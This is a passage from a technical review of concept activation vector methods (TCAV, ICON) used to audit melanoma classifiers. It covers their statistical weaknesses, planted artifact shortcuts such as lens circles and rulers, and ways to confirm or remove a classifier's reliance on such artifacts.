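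Here $T$ is the TCAV score, $w$ is the number of CAVs per criterion (20), and $C$ is either the three criteria that indicate a nevus or the five that indicate melanoma. With two groups of criteria and two target diagnoses, each network gets four such scores per target collection. Suppose the three nevus criteria have TCAV scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for melanoma. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the CDS is their average, 0.6. This average doesn't show that the first criterion goes strongly against the checklist.

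The name is also misleading, because the score measures agreement with the checklist's direction rather than detection. A network that detects veils perfectly but treats them as a sign of a nevus would get a CDS near 0 for veils, while one that ignores veils might get about 0.5.

The choice of target collection hardly affected the results. For networks trained on the same collection, the median CDS differed between target collections by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Schwinghammer and colleagues concluded that what the networks learned about the criteria generalizes to images from new sources, even though their diagnostic accuracy drops on those images.

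### Testing the claim of robustness

A simpler explanation for the small differences could be that only a linear step follows the chosen layer. Aslam and colleagues proved that the target images cannot affect the score in that case, so the CDS would be perfectly stable even in a network that had learned nothing about the criteria.

Schwinghammer and colleagues used the first regularisation or flattening layer after the last convolutional layer taken from the standard design. This layer is close to the output, but they do not describe what comes after it. For each network they recorded the largest difference in CDS between target collections, and the medians of these differences range from 0.013 to 0.030. With a purely linear output and the same CAVs for every target collection, all the differences would be zero. At least half of the networks must therefore have had some non-linear step after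 the layer, so the strict version of the objection does not apply to them.

If the output is only nearly linear, most images will still have sensitivities of the same sign, and the score will barely respond to real changes. For example, if the sensitivities in one collection are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the TCAV score is 0.977. If the mean falls by a quarter in another collection, to 1.5, the score only drops to 0.933. The CDS then averages over several criteria, so rises and falls can cancel. Most scores were close to 0 or 1 for one network selected for its good results. Some networks did respond to the change of collection, and one trained on HAM10000 had a difference of 0.238.

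The conclusion would not follow even if the network were fully non-linear, because the CDS does not measure whether the network recognises a criterion in the new images. The CAVs come from Derm7pt, and the target images are used only as points at which to calculate gradients. The veil can get a high score even if none of these images shows one. The CDS could therefore stay the same even if the lighting in MSK images prevented the networks from recognising veils.

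A more direct test is to apply the fitted boundaries to labelled images from another dataset. Lucieri and colleagues did this for ExAID, and their detection scores for streaks and pigment networks fell almost to chance on ISIC 2017. Different labelling practices may explain some of the drop, but the result does not support the idea that knowledge of the criteria transfers fully to new datasets.

Three further checks would show what the stability means. The first is the share of scores that are exactly 0 or 1, which would reveal a linear output. The second is to compute scores with random CAVs. If these also changed by about 0.02 between collections, the stability would not depend on the dermoscopic criteria. The third and most severe check is to use unrelated target images, such as photographs of furniture. If the CDS stayed the same for those too, it would depend only on the network and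 the CAVs.

A near-linear output would also affect the figure of 78.1%. Suppose every score is 0 or 1 and half of the 160 random CAVs score 1. The difference is then significant in a t-test that allows for unequal variances if at least 15 of a criterion's 20 CAVs have the same score. This could easily happen, because the 20 CAVs share many of their images.

Networks trained on MSK had the lowest median scores, and those trained on BCN20000 had the highest overall. MSK has the fewest images, and BCN20000 has by far the most melanomas, so the amount of training data may explain the difference.

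### All seven criteria at once

Defresne, Coutier and colleagues tested a classifier from the company Torus AI in *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, presented at a French conference in 2024. The network, an EfficientNet-B4, had been trained on 104,000 of the company's own images. The concept images came from the 1,011 cases of the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, the source of Derm7pt. For each checklist criterion, the contrast set combined lesions where the feature was absent with lesions where it was regular or typical. None of the target images appeared in the concept or contrast sets.

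Over ten random splits, all seven criteria scored close to 1 for melanoma and counted against nevus. These include the atypical vascular pattern and irregular blotches, which Lucieri and colleagues had left out. But the researchers did not fit random CAVs and instead assumed that a meaningless concept would score 0.5.

Defresne and colleagues fitted the CAVs to the network's final embedding, the list of numbers that goes into the classification part, and mention no non-linear step between the two linear layers that follow. If there is none, the two layers amount to one linear step, so each run's score can only be 0 or 1, and a CAV that partly represents the diagnosis would easily score 1. The concept sets for all seven criteria also draw on the same melanomas, so the seven results are far from independent.

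The researchers also trained a network on images in which a box covered the whole lesion. It still achieved an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.92 for the original network, so the company's images contain clues to the diagnosis outside the lesion. The original network may use these clues too, although this experiment does not prove it. Its seven high scores for clinical criteria do not rule out that possibility.

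The researchers also trained simple detectors for the seven criteria on the same embedding. On average, these were right 74% to 76% of the time, which they found surprisingly low. In the full collection, a detector that never reported a veil would be right 81% of the time, and one that never reported irregular streaks 75%. The embedding may therefore carry little usable information about some of the criteria that are most important according to the TCAV scores.

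### Comparing TCAV with another method

An explanation may be more trustworthy if two different methods identify the same criteria as important for an image. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, made this comparison for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on 40 test images from PH2. The second method was SHAP, which divides a network's output among its inputs according to how much each contributes. They projected the SHAP values onto the same concepts, so each method produced a list of concept importances for every image.

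Hagiwara and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. The mean similarity was 0.70, whereas two kinds of heat map overlapped by only 13% on average. They treat a similarity of 0.5 or more as high agreement and suggest warning the doctor when it is low.

Similarity varied widely between images, with a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.15. Given the maximum of 1, at least one image must have had a similarity of about 0.2 or less.

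The mean cosine similarity of 0.70 is hard to judge without a baseline. If all importances are positive, it is unremarkable, because two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. If importances can be negative, random lists average 0, and 0.70 is high. The paper does not report a random baseline or the layer used. Both lists also depend on the same set of concepts, so a badly fitted concept could distort both in the same way.

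### How repeatable the results are

The other tests from 2025 and 2026 are more informative about the method than about particular criteria. *MelanomaNet* (2025) uses asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter instead of the checklist. It fits the CAVs in a space of 1,280 features and takes a negative TCAV score to mean that a concept counts against a diagnosis. A score defined as a share of images cannot be negative, so either the program calculates something else or the paper's description is wrong.

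Aslam and colleagues measured how much TCAV scores vary between repeated fits. They trained three networks to separate melanoma from seven other diagnoses in ISIC 2019, and tested eight Derm7pt concepts with 70 images each and 30 runs. With SVM weight vectors, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the network. If half the scores were 0 and half were 1, it would be 0.5. With the pattern, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.23. A single run with an SVM is therefore almost useless for these criteria. The lower variation does not show that the pattern is correct, because a CAV that always pointed towards the diagnosis would also give steady scores.

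Retraining the classifier introduces more variation. Rahman and colleagues compared how TCAV ranked the seven checklist criteria across classifiers, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was 0.32 for classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting values, and 0.07 between different classifiers.

Much of the disagreement between the classifiers seems to come from the concept test rather than from differences in the cues they learned. When Rahman and colleagues instead ranked the criteria by regressing each classifier's logits on estimated criterion scores, the correlation between starting values was 0.98. An auditor can't assume that the most important criterion in one trained network will still rank first after retraining, even with the same data and design.

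### The studies side by side

| Study | Network | Source of concept images | Layer | Null | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucieri and colleagues, 2020 | Inception v4 | Derm7pt, PH2 | mixed_6h | 50 random CAVs, t-test | Directions match the checklist for nevus and melanoma; keratosis resembles melanoma |
| Lucieri and colleagues, 2022 | SEResNeXt | Derm7pt, PH2 | Best layer for each criterion | None for the direction of influence | Detection F1 of 59–79%, falling to 50–57% on outside images |
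| Defresne and colleagues | EfficientNet-B4 | Interactive Atlas, 1,011 cases | Final embedding | None; 0.5 assumed | All seven criteria score near 1 for melanoma |
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | 48 networks of four basic designs | Derm7pt | First regularisation or flattening layer after the convolutions | 160 random CAVs on one network | 78.1% of scores differ from 0.5; target collection changes the median CDS by 0.022 on average |
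| Aslam and colleagues | Inception v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Derm7pt, 70 images per concept | Last five blocks or layers and the pooling layer | Two-sided t-test | Standard deviation between runs of 0.25–0.31 with SVMs, 0.11–0.23 with patterns |
| Hagiwara and colleagues | AlexNet | PH2; 40 test images | Not stated | None stated | Mean cosine similarity of 0.70 between TCAV and SHAP |
| Rahman and colleagues | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, ViT-B/16 | Model-made labels for ISIC 2020 | Several, including the last | Random CAVs | Rankings correlate at 0.32 between starting values |

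## Results with rulers, markings and other artifacts

Nobody knows how strongly the classifiers in these studies rely on streaks or a veil, so researchers can only compare the concept test results with the medical literature. Artifacts allow a firmer check. A researcher can paste one onto the melanomas in the training images, train a classifier that uses it as a shortcut, and check whether a concept test detects it. The researcher can also test for an artifact that was absent from the training images, which a good test should not detect.

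Rane and colleagues did both in August 2026 with ISIC 2019 images. They conclude that CAV methods flag artifacts a classifier has not learned to use, because these methods measure what an auditor can read from a layer rather than what the network uses.

### Ten networks with a planted shortcut

They pasted a dark lens circle onto 0% to 90% of the melanomas, in steps of 10%, and trained one VGG-16 network at each level. They then compared each network's balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses) on test images with circles added at the same level and on the test images without circles. Balanced accuracy was higher with the circles by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at the 10% level, about 1.3 at 40% and 7.0 at 90%.

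Only the melanomas differ between the two test sets. Balanced accuracy averages over eight or nine diagnoses, so a gain of 7.0 points means the share of melanomas the network recognised rose by roughly 60 points.

The measure also understates reliance when the circle is rare, because only melanomas that have a circle and that the network would otherwise miss can raise it. With the circle on 20% of the melanomas, the gain in Rane's networks was between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Pahde and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with the circle on the same share of melanomas, then pasted it onto every test image. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, and the share of other lesions classified as melanoma rose from 4% to 88%. A shortcut that hardly affects accuracy on images like those used in training can therefore make the classifier fail once the artifact appears on benign lesions.

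### Testing for artifacts the network never saw

Rane and colleagues compared their method, ICON, with a linear probe and two versions of TCAV. The linear probe measures how well a linear model can detect the concept in a layer. One version of TCAV uses the weight vector ("classic CAV") and the other uses the pattern ("signal CAV"). Every score is a share of the total over nine artifacts and nine diagnoses.

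In the first test, they used nine sets of images to audit the network trained without circles. The correlation between circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across these sets. In the second, they tested the network trained at the 40% level for a timestamp that appeared in no training set, while the timestamp's correlation with the circle rose from 0.32 to 0.95. They took the correct answer in both tests to be zero.

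| Method | Circle, in a network trained without it | Timestamp, in a network that uses the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Rises with the correlation, up to 12% | Rises with the correlation |
| Classic CAV | High, with no steady trend | Swings between 0.5% and 11% |
| Signal CAV | High, with no steady trend | About 9% throughout |
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |

Most of the real ruler images in this collection show melanomas, so an auditor who fits a CAV to them without matching the diagnoses faces much the same problem.

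The expected value of zero is a reasonable assumption, but a network can respond to a dark circle even if it never saw one in training, for instance because the circle hides the skin around the lesion. Pasting the circle onto clean images and recording the network's logits would test this directly.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues trace the false positives to scoring one concept at a time. ICON instead describes a layer with all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It needs a few hundred images with a label for every concept, and it works in four steps:

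1. The auditor records the layer's activations for each image, then rescales every activation and every label to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. A standard statistical procedure, partial least squares, finds the weighted sum of the labels and the weighted sum of the activations that have the largest covariance. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%.
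3. Within each pair, the auditor ranks the labels by the size of their weights and enters them one by one into a regression that predicts the activation sum. Each label gets credit only for variance that the labels before it left unexplained.
4. Adding up the credits over all pairs gives each label's share of the layer's variance. The rest is the unexplained share, and all the shares together make 1.

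Suppose an activation sum correlates with melanoma at 0.8, the circle correlates with melanoma at 0.6, and the network doesn't use the circle. The circle then correlates with the activation sum at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so on its own it seems to explain 0.48², or 23%, of the variance. In ICON, melanoma has the larger weight and enters first, and it explains 64% of the variance. The circle adds 0%, which leaves 36% unexplained.

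The same rule can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the activation sum is 0.6 times the melanoma label plus 0.3 times the circle label plus noise, and the labels correlate at 0.9. Melanoma enters first and is credited with 75.7% of the variance, while the circle is credited with only 1.7%, although its coefficient is half as large as melanoma's. Rane and colleagues audited their ten networks on images where the correlation was only 0.30, so their results do not show whether ICON would still find the shortcut at 0.9.

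At 0.30, the method found the circle. The circle's share of the logits rose from almost 0% for the clean network to 43% for the one trained at the 90% level. The circle was present in the early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network, since it was in the image. It disappeared over the last few layers of the clean network but remained through to the logits in the 40% network.

The 43% is a share of only the variance that the 18 labels explain. At the logits, the labels left about 55% of the variance unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the 40% network. In the hidden layers, they left about 80% or more unexplained. If the unexplained share at the logits is similar in the 90% network to that in the 40% network, the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the 90% network's logits.

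Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate the correct shares. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON scored 0.22 at the layer before the output, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.39. At the output, a method based on ordinary multiple regression scored 0.14, slightly better than ICON's 0.15.

### Do CAV tests measure only what a layer encodes?

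Linear probes measure only "decodability", meaning whether a concept can be read from the activations. Pahde and colleagues found that CAVs ranked images with a ruler above other images almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99, at every layer they tested in three networks. This result reveals little about whether the diagnosis depends on the ruler.

However, TCAV also uses the gradient of the melanoma logit, which depends on the rest of the network. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement but blame unstable directions and correlated concepts instead.

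In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) used pictures of simple shapes to show that the gradient makes a difference. They trained models that take both images and text so that one feature, such as a square outline, counted strongly against an answer, then audited them on pictures where that feature was correlated with the answer. A score based on CAVs and gradients gave the correct sign for the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a score based only on correlations between the feature and the model's output.

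The two studies are compatible, because Janizek and colleagues tested features that the model used and Rane and colleagues tested artifacts that it presumably did not. The gradient can't show that a direction represents the artifact. When nearly every image with a circle is a melanoma, the circle's CAV points largely towards melanoma, as an unmatched CAV for streaks can. Rane and colleagues deliberately left this correlation in, so their first test shows the result an auditor would get without matching the diagnoses.

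Their scoring also puts TCAV at a disadvantage. They rescaled each TCAV score $q$ to

$$\frac{|q-0.5|}{0.5}$$

which is 0 for a neutral score and 1 for a score of either 0 or 1. Since TCAV counts only signs, a tiny response to the timestamp still gets the maximum if it has the same sign in every image. This is most likely at the last two layers, where Rane and colleagues made their comparison and where the gradient may not vary between images at all.

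They then divided each score by the sum over all 18 labels, so each concept's share depends on the scores of the others. For example, a timestamp score of 1 becomes a share of 9% if the other 17 labels average 0.6, but 16% if they average 0.3.

Without this division, the scores from the linear probe and the signal CAV did change with the planted shortcut, mostly between the clean network and the one trained at the 10% level. The normalised scores therefore understate how well the usual methods detect a real shortcut. But these methods still gave false positives without the division, so normalising did not cause them.

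ICON does not use the gradient. At a hidden layer, it also measures only what the layer encodes, after adjusting for the other labels. At the logits, its result describes the output, but as an association in one set of images, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with a targeted test.

### Artifacts that nobody thought to test

All these methods assume that the auditor has listed the right artifact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the auditor has not. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on this cue only if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to that class more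 than 85% of the time.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested for the planted cue itself. When they tested only ordinary concepts, the scores of a network that relied on the cue did not differ significantly from those of a clean network, so an auditor would have had no warning of that reliance.

Adebayo and colleagues also found few false alarms in clean networks, unlike Rane and colleagues. One possible reason is that Rane and colleagues closely tied the artifact to the diagnosis in their audit images. The scoring methods also differ, since Adebayo and colleagues tested whether whole sets of scores differed instead of comparing normalised shares.

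In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw TCAV scores, some saw another kind of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 in the control group. Among people who saw TCAV scores, it was 3 for those who didn't know which cues to look for and 2 for those who did. Those who knew which cues to look for and saw TCAV scores were the only group that rejected these classifiers.

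A concept test thus finds only artifacts that someone thought to test. If an audit finds that a classifier does not rely on rulers, ink or band-aids, the classifier may still rely on coloured stickers. ICON's unexplained share is meant to warn that the list of tested concepts is incomplete, but it would be hard to act on for skin images because it was larger in the clean network than in the one with the shortcut, and it also includes anything the layer encodes non-linearly.

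*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argued that some explanation methods may reveal unsuspected cues after all, and proposed a common scale for comparing the methods. Later researchers have mostly tried to generate the list of candidate cues automatically.

Pahde and colleagues grouped melanoma images by which internal features had contributed to a ResNet-50's score, and one of the unusual groups consisted of images with rulers. Grouping ordinary heat maps scattered these images, presumably because rulers appear in many positions. When the researchers grouped the network's features instead of the images, they found hair and a bluish tint for melanoma, and band-aids for nevus. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found red skin and band-aids among the features that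 a VGG-16 used strongly against melanoma, while rulers counted slightly in favour of it.

Janizek and colleagues tested the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatological terms. A second model, trained to match pictures with text, rated how well each word matched each photograph, and the researchers fitted a CAV to each word's ratings. For one classifier, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that most raised the predicted probability of malignancy. The photographs that best matched these two CAVs showed the blue and purple ink of surgical markings, not tattoos or bleeding.

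Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a model to describe images in words that distinguish them from other images, without giving it the name of any artifact. On 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" for the coloured calibration patches that appear beside benign lesions. They used these phrases to find and remove training images with a patch. Of the images they flagged, 95.5% contained a patch, and they flagged 83.4% of all images with a patch.

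Their classifier was a simple linear model that took the descriptions as input. Before the clean-up, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion changed its prediction to benign 74.9% of the time. Retraining on the remaining images reduced this to 59.9%, which is still a serious weakness.

These methods add to the list, but a person still has to recognise the artifact on it. Xiang and colleagues used labels for the patches to decide which descriptions to filter on. Pahde and colleagues warn that a dominant shortcut may not look unusual, because the network applies it to so many images.

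### Confirming that a classifier uses an artifact

When a concept test flags an artifact, the most direct check is to insert it into images that lack it. If $x_i$ is an image and $x_i^{+}$ is the same image with the artifact, the average effect on the melanoma logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(z(x_i^{+}) - z(x_i)\right)$$

The auditor should also report the change in accuracy, because the same change in logit can leave one diagnosis intact and reverse another. In a classifier with two diagnoses, a ruler that raises the melanoma logit of a nevus from −4 to −2 raises the probability of melanoma from 2% to 12%, and the diagnosis stays the same. A rise from −1 to +1 takes the probability from 27% to 73%, and the classifier misdiagnoses the nevus as melanoma. It also makes sense to insert a grey bar or another meaningless object of similar size in the same place for comparison,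 because any edit may change the network's output.

Janizek and colleagues confirmed their finding about ink by drawing blue and purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin, which raised the model's probability of malignancy. The probability rose on dark skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but on light skin it rose only when the prompt contained none. The CAV scores had predicted this difference. An auditor who averaged over all skin types, or tried only one kind of prompt, would have missed it.

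The auditor can also remove a real artifact, by cropping it out or painting over it, and check whether the logit changes. This avoids the question of whether a pasted artifact looks real, but cropping also removes skin, and painting leaves traces. Another option is to remove the lesion and keep everything else. *CAMEO* (2026) cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate without the lesion. This implies that the rest of the image contains usable clues, but it doesn't show which ones.

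A heat map is weaker confirmation than either. In *CAMEO*, a common heat-map method kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. *CAMEO* attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges, so a highlighted ruler may not mean that the classifier relies on it.

The third option is to leave the image alone and suppress the direction inside the network. In a method that Anders and colleagues introduced, the auditor replaces the activations $a$ of an image with

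$$a' = a - \left(h^{\top}a - \mu\right)h$$

where $h$ is the artifact's CAV, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average of $h^{\top}a$ over images without the artifact. Afterwards $h^{\top}a' = \mu$, so along this direction the image looks like an average clean one. If the classifier was using the artifact, the logit should move towards its value for the clean version of the image.

Pahde and colleagues suppressed the lens circle direction in a ResNet-50 trained on data where 20% of the melanoma images had the circle. Before suppression, the model's accuracy was 87% on clean images and 28% when every image had a circle. Suppressing the direction only in selected images, such as those whose activations indicated a circle, raised accuracy on the images with circles to 60% and left accuracy on clean images at 87%. The circle direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the drop in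 accuracy.

After this correction, the TCAV score for the circle was only 0.07 from the neutral 0.5, even though circles still lowered the network's accuracy by 27 points. Pahde and colleagues found a clearer example in a network they trained on heart traces. A planted burst of noise raised its false alarms for one condition from 0% to 43%, yet the TCAV score was only 0.06 from neutral before any correction. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores an artifact.

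Dreyer and colleagues proposed retraining a model with a penalty on the gradient along the CAV. Retraining the ResNet-50 this way brought its accuracy on images with a circle close to its accuracy on clean ones. It also moved the TCAV score to 0.5, but this doesn't independently confirm the improvement, because the penalty acts on the same gradient used to calculate TCAV. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that removing the artifact-related parts of their VGG-16 improved its performance on clean images, but only retraining substantially reduced the influence of the artifacts.

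Suppressing a direction can show that it affects the classifier's output, but not that the artifact does. If a ruler CAV points partly towards melanoma, suppressing it will lower the melanoma logit even in images without a ruler. The auditor should therefore also suppress the direction in clean images of melanomas, where the logit should stay about the same if the direction represents only the ruler. When Pahde and colleagues suppressed the circle direction in every image instead of selected ones, accuracy on clean images was 82% instead of 87%, so the direction probably also carried some information about the lesions.

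## How the choice of concept images changes the result

Two auditors can test the same classifier for the same criterion and reach opposite results because they used different example images. The images may differ by chance, and collecting more of them helps only with this source of disagreement. The auditors may also have taken images from different collections or compared them with different contrast sets, or one of them may have picked images in which a second criterion is unusually common.

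### Twenty-five images against 237

Lucieri's Derm7pt selection contains 237 images with irregular streaks, while PH2 contains only 25 with regression structures. A formula that Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive for the pattern shows how much this matters. The pattern $h$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, and its covariance is

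$$\operatorname{Cov}(h) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{contrast}}}{n_{\text{contrast}}}$$

where each $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in one set and each $n$ is the number of images. If the activations vary about equally in both sets, the variance of a balanced fit is proportional to $2/n$. This is 0.080 for 25 images per set and 0.0084 for 237, so the smaller set gives 9.5 times the variance and 3.1 times the standard error.

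Adding contrast images reduces the variance only to a limit. Using all 175 PH2 images that show no regression lowers the figure from 0.080 to 0.046, but no number of contrast images can bring it below 1/25, or 0.040. In a balanced fit, half of the variance comes from the concept images, so an auditor who repeats the fit with new contrast images but the same concept set will measure only the other half.

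Suppose the chance part of the fitted vector is half as long as the true difference when each set has 237 images. With 25 images per set, it would be 1.54 times as long. In a space with many dimensions, the chance part is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the fitted vector would be about 27 degrees from the true difference with 237 images and 57 degrees with 25. Two independent fits would have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with 237 images per set and 0.30 with 25.

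Schnoor and colleagues assume in *α-TCAV* that sensitivities are normally distributed. Under that assumption, if an image's sensitivity has the correct sign in 98% of fits with 237 concept images, it has the correct sign in only 75% of fits with 25. If the true sensitivity is zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative with either number of concept images.

Extra images may reduce the variance of a CAV less when it is the weight vector of an SVM than when it is a difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the total variance of CAVs in a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$, where $N$ is the number of random contrast images. In one layer, the curve for the difference of means falls from 0.30 at 25 images to 0.04 at 237, while the curve for the SVM falls only from 0.61 to 0.50 because the constant $b$ makes up most of its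 value.

They also found that larger concept sets generally made both the CAV and the sensitivities more stable on image, tabular and text data. The TCAV score improved less regularly because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. They warn that a large concept set can still illustrate the concept poorly.

An auditor can check for chance by splitting the concept and contrast images into two halves and fitting a CAV to each. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is $c$, the pattern from all the images should have a similarity of about

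$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}$$

to the one that unlimited images from the same source would give. In the example above, $c$ would be about 0.67 for the 237 images and 0.17 for the 25, which gives 0.89 and 0.54. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier.

### Images from another collection

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same network twice, once using images from ADE20k and once using images from Pascal. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. ADE20k contains 19,733 images and Pascal contains 10,103, all with labels for objects and their parts.

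They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two collections combined. The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for each concept, one from each collection, had a mean cosine similarity below 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock". For comparison, two random directions in 512 dimensions, the width of that network's last layer, usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09.

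Changing the concept images also changed other kinds of explanation. A simple model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels used grandstand, goal and ice rink to predict "hockey arena" with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names individual units of the network gave 60 of 123 units very different names with the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the datasets contain different things; dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

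A low cosine similarity between two concept vectors doesn't prove that their TCAV scores would differ, because two vectors at right angles can both raise a logit. Chance also lowers the similarity, so an auditor who compares two image collections should first measure how similar two vectors from the same collection are.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A bathtub and a shower, for example, were harder to recognise than a bathroom. The researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most dermoscopic criteria. Their CAVs rarely exceed 75% accuracy even in networks that detect melanoma well, though unreliable labels account for some of this low accuracy.

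Their third finding, from a study with 125 participants, is that people recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. A checklist of seven criteria is short enough for readers by this standard.

Lucieri and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiment for skin lesions, testing one classifier with CAVs from both Derm7pt and PH2. A typical pigment network and regular dots and globules favoured nevus over melanoma with either dataset, although PH2 supplied far fewer examples.

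The sources seem to disagree on seborrheic keratosis. With concept images from Derm7pt, regular dots and globules should have lowered the keratosis score, since the keratosis score mostly followed the melanoma score. With images from PH2, Lucieri and colleagues report a high keratosis score for every criterion except a typical network, so regular dots and globules would have raised it.

The PH2 and Derm7pt sets also differ in size and in their contrast images. In PH2, every lesion without a typical network has an atypical one, whereas many of the Derm7pt contrast images have no network at all. To isolate the effect of the source, an auditor can reduce the Derm7pt sets to the size of the PH2 sets and use the same kind of contrast. The auditor can then check whether the CAV from each collection correctly ranks the other collection's labelled images. If both CAVs do, and the TCAV scores still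 disagree, the disagreement is unlikely to come from a failure to recognize the criterion.

### What happened to a melanoma study when the contrast set changed

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used CAVs to correct classifiers that rely on artifacts. They grouped heat maps to find candidate artifacts, then fitted CAVs for these and for 12 clinical features from Derm7pt. They report that 20 to 70 example images per concept are enough. They then replaced the network's final layers with a small, interpretable model whose only input was each image's position along the CAVs. A user could mark a concept as irrelevant, and further training penalised the model for responding to it.

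Yan and colleagues tested their method on ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 ISIC images that they assembled in five parts. In the training images of each part, one artifact appears in every image of one class. For instance, every benign training image in one part has a ruler beside the lesion. The other four artifacts are dark corners, dark borders, hairs and air pockets. Yan and colleagues concluded that artifacts such as dark corners, rulers and hairs can seriously mislead networks trained on ISIC images, and that their method removes the model's reliance on them and makes it focus on clinical features.

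That second conclusion holds only if each CAV represents the feature it is named after. If the vector for irregular streaks also responded to dark corners, the model could still use dark corners through that vector after a user switched off "dark corners".

Nicolson and colleagues examined this requirement. ConfDerm was not publicly available, so they used their own ISIC 2019 melanoma classifier (AUC 0.91) and the same 12 Derm7pt features. They labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand, and used 30 random contrast sets for each concept. They also computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not done, so their results are evidence about how such CAVs behave, not about whether the correction method worked.

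It was unclear which contrast images Yan and colleagues used. Nicolson and colleagues first tried random images. Because the clinical CAVs were so inaccurate, they then tried images in which an expert had marked the feature as absent.

Nicolson and colleagues then compared the CAVs. Several of the features come in opposite forms, such as regular and irregular streaks, and they expected the CAVs for such pairs to have negative or at least low cosine similarities. With the "absent" contrast images, the opposites were often the most similar pairs. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept except irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. With random contrast images, the pattern disappeared. They suggest that the CAVs for opposites were similar because they shared a contrast set.

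The TCAV scores had seemed plausible, since they hardly depended on the contrast set, and atypical and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, because one was too inaccurate and the other did not represent the features named in its labels. The artifact CAVs were more accurate, but with them the researchers found only weak evidence that the network responded to dark corners.

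A similarity of 0.11 is small, equivalent to an angle of 84 degrees between the vectors. A positive value is not necessarily a mistake, because lesions with regular vessels and lesions with irregular vessels both have visible vessels, which the "absent" images lack. Both vectors should therefore point partly towards "vessels present".

A layer with two activations illustrates this. Suppose visible vessels raise the first activation by 2, and the second is +1 for irregular vessels, −1 for regular ones and 0 if there are none. Half of the lesions in the random images have vessels, and regular and irregular vessels are equally common. The melanoma logit has the gradient (−1, 1.5), so the presence of vessels lowers it and their irregularity raises it. The vectors are patterns before scaling.

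| Contrast images | Regular vessels | Irregular vessels | Cosine similarity | Sensitivity to "irregular vessels" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Random lesions | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | +0.5 |
| The opposite kind | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | −1 | +3 |

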